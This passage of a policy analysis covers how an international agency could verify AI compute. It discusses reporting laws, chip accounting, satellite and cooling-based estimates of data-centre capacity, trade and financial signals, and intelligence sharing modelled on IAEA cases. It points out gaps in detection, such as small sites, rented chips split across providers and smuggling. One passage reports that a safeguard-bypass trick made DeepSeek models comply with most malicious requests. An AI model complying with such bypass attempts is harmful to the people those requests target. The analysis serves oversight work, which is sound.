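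This second trigger is essential because a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. If the filing period began only then, a developer could finish the run and still have more than a week to file. A developer that plans a run of that size knows before starting that it will pass the threshold. However, it doesn't need the Commission's permission to begin, and if it said it had not foreseen the final size, that would be hard to disprove.

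The Act also requires developers to document how they built a model. Its Annex XI, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. An agency would want to compare these figures. But developers keep the documentation for the authorities to request, so the Commission does not automatically receive a continuous record.

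For models with systemic risk, the Act's *Article 55*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes duties to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission has published a template for the incident reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file early. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

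California's reporting rules focus more on danger than on hardware. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are valuable because they cover models that the public has never seen. When these developers release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and the internal-use summaries.

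The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this and adds a kind of registration. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, listing their business names, addresses, main owners and three people to contact, and renew it every two years. An agency could use these statements to find out whom to call, but they contain nothing about chips or training runs. The office can consider further reporting requirements.

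Both laws have gaps. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP, but it does not have to tell the state at that point. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a thief could copy an advanced model without triggering a report. Because of the revenue limit, a new company with wealthy investors but few sales would not have to submit the quarterly summaries. Both laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so they would reveal little about a government project.

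These reports also do not go to an international body, and the offices that receive them are state rather than national authorities. California's office may forward incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's may send them to "other governmental entities". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this type. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, so all three could lose their force.

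The United States briefly had something closer to a chip declaration. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to disclose the location and total power of very large computing clusters. The initial threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode suggests that the country with the largest AI companies could administer such a report, but also that a declaration resting on a president's order can be revoked in a day.

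China's filing rules, by contrast, are mainly meant to control what reaches the public. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, providers of services that could sway public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extend this duty to chatbots and similar products and add a security assessment. During an inspection, officials can ask a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

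These powers let regulators learn more about a company's methods than the American laws do. But the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and they set no FLOP threshold. A large model that a company used only for its own research, or that a military laboratory trained, would not appear in the public filings. The EU likewise exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency that only pooled what governments already receive would know a lot about commercial products but almost nothing about state programmes. It would also lack the chip inventory, which none of these laws requires.

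### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration can contain false information or leave something out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a research centre the inspectors visited.

An inspector can check that a data centre's declaration is correct by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 59 gives her a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, she needs a sample of about 300. She can check either sample in a day in a hall of 20,000 chips. The test is reliable only if the operator doesn't choose the sample and the labels are hard to forge. She can also compare the inventory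 with electricity bills.

Declared training runs need a separate check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to estimate the computing power used to train a model either from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The agency can make both estimates and check whether they agree.

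A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would take about seventeen and a half days to train it. If the site's logs show the chips busy on this job for 35 days, half the time needs an explanation. The developer may have repeated a failed stage, used the chips less efficiently than it expected, or trained a second model. An inspector couldn't tell which from this comparison alone, but would know to ask about the extra time.

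None of these checks would uncover an undeclared site, or the undeclared runs that the Joint Research Centre's collection also treats as a problem. To look for signs of either, the agency could start by tracing where all the chips went after they left the factories.

### A worked chip balance

IAEA analysts check a state's nuclear material accounts by taking the stock at the start of a period, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with the stock at the end. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal because scales are imprecise and a little material sticks to pipes, so the analysts judge it against the expected measurement error.

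An agency could draw up a similar balance for chips. The figures below are invented and treat every chip as an H100.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Supplied by manufacturers | 1,000,000, plus or minus 5% |
| Present at declared sites | 930,000 |
| Scrapped, with certificates | 20,000 |
| Unexplained gap | 50,000 |

The error on the supply figure is also 50,000, so the true gap could be anything from zero to 100,000. A group of states that had declared every chip could easily produce this result, so the agency would have no grounds for an accusation. But if the 50,000 chips exist and someone has connected them, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days at 40% utilisation, and would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ ceiling in 14 hours.

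A better estimate of supply would help, but probably not enough. One thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The agency would have to know the total to within 0.1% to notice that many missing from a stock of a million. The task gets harder as the industry grows. If there were ten million chips, a 5% error would be half a million chips.

Estimating a total in parts reduces some errors. Suppose ten factories each supply 100,000 chips and the agency estimates each factory's output to within 5%. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the error in the total falls to about 16,000 chips. If all ten estimates depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as the share of chips that fail testing, the errors can add up to 50,000 chips, which is still 5% of the total.

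Serial numbers would make a bigger difference, because the agency could compare a list of every chip that left the factory with the lists from declared sites. If a chip was unaccounted for, the agency could contact its last known buyer. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so such a list seems practical for future production. It would be much harder to reconstruct for chips already sold, because some have passed through several resellers and a few have reached places their makers did not intend.

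### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is a known reason for such gaps. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through front companies in third countries and send them on. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain outsiders remain even after close study of court cases, press reports and online sales. The estimate covers only one year, so it does not give the total stock of smuggled chips in December 2026.

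The middle estimate is nearly three times the gap in the invented balance. In a real balance, smuggled chips would count as supplied because the manufacturer has sold them. But the country named on the export papers no longer has them, and the country that does may not know or may not want to say. A company that listed smuggled chips in its inventory would be giving evidence that its supplier had broken American law, and might expect to lose its supply. If the agency wanted those chips in the register, states might have to agree not to punish anyone who declared old stock before a certain date. The US government would probably dislike such an amnesty because it would reward people who had evaded its controls.

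Cloud computing leads to a different error, because a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing anything. The global balance stays correct, since the chips sit in a declared building, but the national figures become misleading. A state with 50,000 chips at home whose companies rent another 200,000 abroad has access to five times as many chips as its inventory lists.

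At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 50,000 H100s for 58 days would cost about $140 million, which a large company could easily afford. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud providers, none of which would see the whole run. The amount of capacity that companies rent across borders today is difficult to estimate, because the contracts are private and may name a subsidiary or a reseller as the customer.

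MIRI's draft would require each state to report training runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. If a cluster is rented, the responsible state could be the one where the chips are, the one where the customer is based, or both, and each might assume the other had reported the run. The simplest remedy would be to require reports from both the cloud provider and the customer for rentals above a certain size. The provider would report the customer, the number of chips and the hours, while the customer would report the provider and the planned run. The agency could then match the two reports, as it would for a shipment of chips.

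## What can be seen from outside a country

A state can't easily stop foreign satellites from photographing a data centre that it has left out of its declarations. Companies sell such photographs, and researchers without access to secrets have used them to map what they estimate is close to half of the world's AI computing capacity. The agency could start the same work before any state gave it powers. It could also study electricity, trade and company records, and test the models that developers release.

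### Data centres from above

A large AI data centre needs a lot of equipment outside its walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish it from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts can follow the early stages of construction in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers about ten metres. They need pixels of about 50 centimetres to identify the equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. A recent image that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

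Satellite images are best for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with companies' announcements. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced that work had begun on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the previous day confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation was still bare in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised that the data centre would be operating by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better. An agency that relied on the original date would have counted the 100 MW more than a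 year early.

The study's other case is Colossus, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The agency could compare a state's declaration with the equipment on the ground in the same way. The study also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as one the local utility had labelled. The utility's announcement gave the same figure.

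Ordinary images are less useful once builders have finished, because little changes outside. Thermal cameras may help. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays in a narrow range all day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a warm roof. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this to future research, so the likely error of estimates from thermal images is unknown.

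Finding a site is harder than watching it. According to the same study, satellite images are poorly suited to discovering data centres from scratch, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI's researchers have found sites this way, but usually with a hint. For example, they knew from news reports that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

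### From cooling units to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. An analyst who knows how much heat a site's cooling units can remove can therefore estimate how much power its computers use. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because they often have little direct information about power.

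Epoch AI starts with the type of cooling unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. By comparing these features with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, its researchers estimate what one unit can do. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

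IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same machines as the AI chips, and the IT overhead of 1.14 covers the remaining computing equipment. The researchers usually calculate the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other operators.

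The cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, was estimated at 210.5 MW from a count of its cooling towers, which showed seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under the industry's standard conversion.

Permits also provide a separate way to estimate a site's power. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. A permit for forty generators of 2.5 MW each would then suggest a 100 MW site, with 71 to 83 MW of IT power. This method increasingly underestimates the power of the largest AI sites, because some operators back up only part of the load.

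The researchers rarely know which chips a data centre contains, so they infer the type from its owner and opening date. For instance, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 contains Nvidia B200 chips. They convert the result into H100-equivalents using each chip's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

Each step adds some error. Manufacturers' data suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, but where the researchers had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW would probably have between 71 and 140 MW. This may be slightly optimistic, because they adjusted the model to fit some of the estimates they compared it with.

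Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

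### Horinger and Colossus 2

The method also works outside the United States, though with more guesswork. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power.

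Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates how much of the site's 286 MW capacity was in use. Some satellite images showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the picture. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Applying a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area reduces the 286 MW to about 216 MW, and leaving out the fourth building reduces it further to 170 MW.

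Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales over time that the three buildings contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the capacity of an H100, so the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents. They checked this against Huawei's total sales and found that this one campus would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs available by August, which they thought plausible.

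They compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the newer and larger data centre in Memphis, which SpaceX now owns. The table uses the same figures, including those from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the estimate | 6 November 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Main chips | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| IT power in use | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents |
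| Capacity per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. An agency that compared only electricity would overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The 7% is uncertain, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2's capacity, so the ranking of the two sites seems reliable.

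If Horinger's fourth building opens in December as expected, the campus will have about 104,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of the August figure for Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 then reaches its projected size in early 2027, that percentage will fall to about 6%.

Colossus 2 is also a useful test of the method, because SpaceX described the site in a securities filing. The filing implies at least 830 MW for the AI servers, or 946 MW with the other computing equipment. Epoch AI had estimated about 850 MW from images of the cooling units and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. Both estimates are within about 10% of either figure from the filing.

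### What the public maps miss

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. In early December Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of global capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are still in the United States, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

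A site can fall below that size and still matter. Suppose a company installs 50,000 H100s in one building. Scher and colleagues give the power of one H100 as 700 W. Adding the rest of the server and its share of the networking roughly doubles this to 1.4 kW, so the building would draw:

50,000 × 1.4 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW

With cooling, the total would be 84 to 98 MW, still under 100. Yet these chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling in 14 hours. Epoch AI lists some sites of this size and smaller, but it is much more likely to miss one this small than one as large as Colossus.

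Estimating chips from power adds more uncertainty. 70 MW would support about 33,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and about 82,000 at that of Colossus 2. An analyst who found the building but couldn't identify its chips would have to report the whole range.

The method doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

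Outsiders also often don't know who uses a site, because cloud companies keep many of their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 108,000 H100-equivalents, more than at Horinger. It names the Chinese company ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. For five leading developers, all part of American companies, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates chip use from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using its computing power without something like a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The agency would have the same problem. It could use a map of buildings to help assign chips to a territory, but it would need contracts or reports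 to assign them to a national AI development programme.

### Electricity, trade and money

If the agency knew how much electricity a site used, it could estimate the computation done there. Running at full power for 30 days, the 70 MW building would use about 50 GWh, enough for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. If the agency didn't know the chip type, the plausible range would be about 3.5 to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that such rough measurements may detect only large violations. They note that economists have similarly used electricity consumption to question China's official growth figures.

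The agency would have trouble getting the readings, though, because utilities hold them, and a utility in a state with something to hide is unlikely to cooperate. Power lines and substations are visible from above, but Scher and colleagues point out that aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, which it describes as probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An agency could realistically check that many. The list of possible sites for smaller clusters would be far longer, because their power use is much like that of a hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. Power data is therefore more useful for checking a suspicious building than for finding one.

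Customs records could show where chips are going before anyone has built a data centre for them. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. Estimating the number of chips from these records would involve some guesswork, because customs categories often combine AI servers with other computers. If a country imported $1 billion of servers at an assumed $35,000 to $50,000 per AI chip, it would have received between 20,000 and 29,000 chips. If half of the money went on ordinary servers, both numbers would halve. Smuggled chips make the error larger still, and estimates of how many are smuggled into China vary very widely.

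Financial records are a useful cross-check because AI data centres are so expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $2.7 billion for the 70 MW building. A listed company would find it hard to leave such a sum out of its accounts, although the accounts may not show which site it paid for. Epoch AI also uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to count all AI chips. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The agency could use this kind of count as the supply side of a chip balance.

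For smaller or better-disguised purchases, Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusual orders of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. They cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. They give no error rates for customs or financial monitoring of AI, and none seem to exist. Bank reports, unlike satellite images, are confidential, so the agency would depend on governments to pass them on.

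### The IAEA's open-source database

An agency that collected this material would need a way to sort it. The IAEA's Open Source Information System (OSIS), a database of news reports, papers and posts, is a good model. According to Krawec, it can store photographs, video and audio as well as text, and its labels include the publisher and the relevant stage of nuclear fuel production. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day keeping the database in order, and they use its items in the IAEA's yearly review of each state.

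Krawec's "OSIS for AI" would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures, leaks and chip shipping information. It would label this material by country, company, model and hardware. The IAEA keeps its database internal, but she would make this one public. Since it needs no state's consent, independent researchers could start it, and the agency could later take it over or use it. Krawec accepts that the coverage would be incomplete.

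A database that relied on English sources and American permits would make China's programme look smaller and less advanced than it is. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of leading models. Among the notable developers it studied, only the Chinese company Zhipu AI mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents, although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too. Some of the information appeared only in Chinese-language announcements.

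Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If twenty news sites had copied Khazna's claim about its steel structures, the database would contain twenty-one items from one source. Analysts would have to trace each claim to its origin before treating agreement between items as confirmation. Evidence from people who had no part in the announcement, such as equipment suppliers, would be stronger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and documents could help to reveal a hidden site.

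### Testing released models

Governments can study a foreign programme by testing its products. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Because DeepSeek had released the models' parameters, the office could run them on its own servers. The best American model in the comparison did better than the DeepSeek models on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

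Part of the error in such a test's score is easy to calculate. If a model solves 60% of 200 tasks, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the agency should ignore small differences between countries. The conditions of the test cause a larger error, because a model that scores low with one group of testers may score higher with another.

Testers who have the parameters can also estimate the size of the training run. They can count the parameters exactly, but they usually have to guess the amount of training data. The hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 10 trillion tokens, but would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ for 30 trillion. The EU's threshold for systemic risk falls between these two figures.

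A government that tests a rival's models has an interest in the result. The agency could produce more credible findings by running the same tests on every country's models and publishing the method. However, it would still test only what developers chose to release.

### Promises not to hide

States have sometimes agreed to make themselves easier to observe. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (NTM) or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so factories that already had roofs could keep them.

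The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) repeated both promises. For up to three years, it also let either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the shelters at a base for certain long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles outside. The host had to start within six hours of the request and leave everything in view until twelve hours after it. New START, in 2010, again banned interference and concealment. It explicitly applied the concealment ban to missile test ranges but exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

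MIRI's drafts apply this precedent to AI through a clause on national technical means. Wasil and colleagues also think commitments like those in START would make remote sensing more effective. For data centres, such a clause might require operators to leave cooling equipment and power connections in open view, or to notify the agency before covering them, but it would have to exempt ordinary roofs and noise barriers. Its main benefit would be to let the agency question an unusual cover without first proving what was underneath.

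The old clauses protected only the signatories' own satellites and sensors. An AI agreement would have to extend that protection to images that the agency buys. Governments that license commercial satellite companies can restrict what those companies sell, so they would also need to promise not to block sales to the agency.

Even a state that kept all these promises would reveal little about what its chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states can use outside observation to understand the broad shape of each other's activities, such as investment in computing and power, but can't reliably learn the details of the computations. At Horinger, for example, the fans would turn the same way whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers'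 questions. According to the report, outside observation is mainly useful for making it harder for states to get away with false or incomplete declarations. Hacking and espionage are also likely to reveal important facts, the report says, but neither is likely to provide reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

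## Intelligence services and insiders as sources

Intelligence services already collect secrets about foreign AI programmes. An agency would have to persuade them to share what they find, and then decide how much of it to believe. It could also hear from insiders, the people who work on a programme or supply it. They often know what the chips are being used for, which an observer outside the building can't see.

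### What governments collect for themselves

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes some of its instructions to its intelligence services. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, includes an instruction to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. The intelligence services share the job with the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two White House bodies. The instruction has no deadline or budget and is a single line in a chapter about encouraging Americans to use AI. The chapter also includes an instruction for defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

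In December, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for collecting and analysing foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and for sharing it with departments that handle export controls, regulation and research. The act also created a manager for all intelligence collection on China, a post that lasts until the end of 2030. The director must send Congress lists of Chinese companies, universities and other bodies that support the Chinese military. Such lists would help an international agency, because satellite images rarely show whether a data centre's customers are civilian or military.

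In 2026 the government drew AI companies into this work. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that directs the FBI and the ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading developers, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would start a three-year pilot for sharing intelligence with those developers and require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of AI technology. The bill was not yet law when the committee reported it in August.

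*China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American laboratories on where Chinese AI work is advancing or struggling. If the report is right, the CIA already shares intelligence on Chinese AI with China's commercial competitors. China could then reasonably ask whether an American tip to an international agency was meant to enforce a rule or to slow down a competitor.

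Other countries collect intelligence too, although they publish less about it. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). An intelligence service can use the same access to steal a method and to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

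### A finding made public

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published some of what they had learned about Chinese AI in a joint advisory on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which models each company targeted and describes how the company disguised its requests.

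Much of the evidence probably came from the American companies, which can see such requests in their logs. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers had reported suspicious extraction through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations early in 2026, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory added an official attribution and a judgement about what the Chinese government knew.

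An international agency could check some of these claims by asking the companies for samples of their logs and looking for groups of accounts that behaved alike. Even the published figures allow a rough check. CyberScoop describes millions of requests spread across different accounts and platforms. A few billion tokens over a few million requests comes to about a thousand tokens each, a normal length for a detailed answer. The claim about the Chinese government is much harder to check, because the agency would need to know whether it came from an intercepted message, an informant or an analyst's inference.

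The advisory is also an unusually easy case for disclosure. The companies wanted the accusation made public, and the accused already knew that the companies kept logs. An intelligence service that had learned the same thing from an informant at DeepSeek would have had much more to lose by publishing it.

### How a service would pass on a secret

An intelligence service might intercept a message in which an engineer complains about the cooling at an undeclared site, gives its location and mentions 20,480 chips. Few people would know the exact number, so repeating it could lead the engineer's government to him or reveal that someone was reading his messages.

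The service would first remove such traces. It might tell the agency only that a building at certain coordinates probably contains more than 10,000 AI chips. This protects the source but removes details that would help the agency judge whether the source was reliable. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes the same problem at the IAEA, where a country may degrade photographs of a suspected site before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. Blurring an image of a data centre from 30 centimetres a pixel to a metre would leave the shape of the building visible but make it impossible to count the cooling fans.

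The coordinates may still be enough, because the agency could order a commercial image of the same place, count the fans itself, and have evidence it could show to anyone. Services should therefore give a precise location even when they can say little else.

A tip would normally come with originator control, the rule that nobody may pass it on without the supplier's consent. Scher and colleagues note that under such arrangements even an oversight body may need permission to see the information. The rule can also hide duplication, so if two countries report the same site, the agency may not realise that both reports came from one informant. It should at least ask each supplier whether its report is first-hand and whether it has given the report to anyone else.

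The agency would also need somewhere safe to receive the tip. In December 1991 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, proposed a unit of two specialists who would report directly to him. They would have received information from other states, analysed it and advised him whether to use it (Maslov and Ustinov, *IAEA Verification Activities*, 2020). A unit that small limits leaks but gives two people a great deal of influence. An AI agency would probably want a few more specialists, from different countries, and computers that are not connected to its ordinary network.

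Finally, the agency would have to decide what to tell the accused state. It could ask about a building without explaining its interest, or show an image it had bought. It could show the intelligence service's documents only if the service agreed. The agency should settle what it may disclose when it accepts the tip, because an AI developer could finish a training run while officials were still negotiating.

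The IAEA ran into this difficulty with Iran. In 2008 it reported that it had received much of its material on alleged weapons research only in electronic form, and that it was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran dismissed the material as forged. The IAEA could not let Iran's experts examine the material properly, or show other states that Iran had failed a fair test.

### North Korea, 1992–93

Blix made his proposal because Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. He warned that the IAEA would be a "paper tiger" if it relied only on what officials in Baghdad told it. Western states supported him, while the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, feared that the proposal would make the IAEA dependent on national intelligence services. In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the IAEA's main decision-making body, confirmed that the IAEA could use additional information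 and check whether declarations were complete. According to Maslov and Ustinov, however, the Board did not take up Blix's call for all states to hand over what they knew about violations.

North Korea soon tested these powers. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from a single batch of damaged fuel. Samples that inspectors took at the plant suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two places that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. That waste could have shown how much plutonium the plant had produced.

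In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both places. The Board saw the American photographs in a closed session and supported him. North Korea replied that the sites were military, refused access, and announced in March that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

The intelligence was persuasive because it fitted the IAEA's own samples, but it did not get the inspectors into the two sites. A 1994 agreement between Washington and Pyongyang froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The equivalent evidence for AI might be a secret image of an undeclared building, together with the agency's own chip accounts showing that 20,000 chips had gone missing nearby.

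### Iran, from 2002

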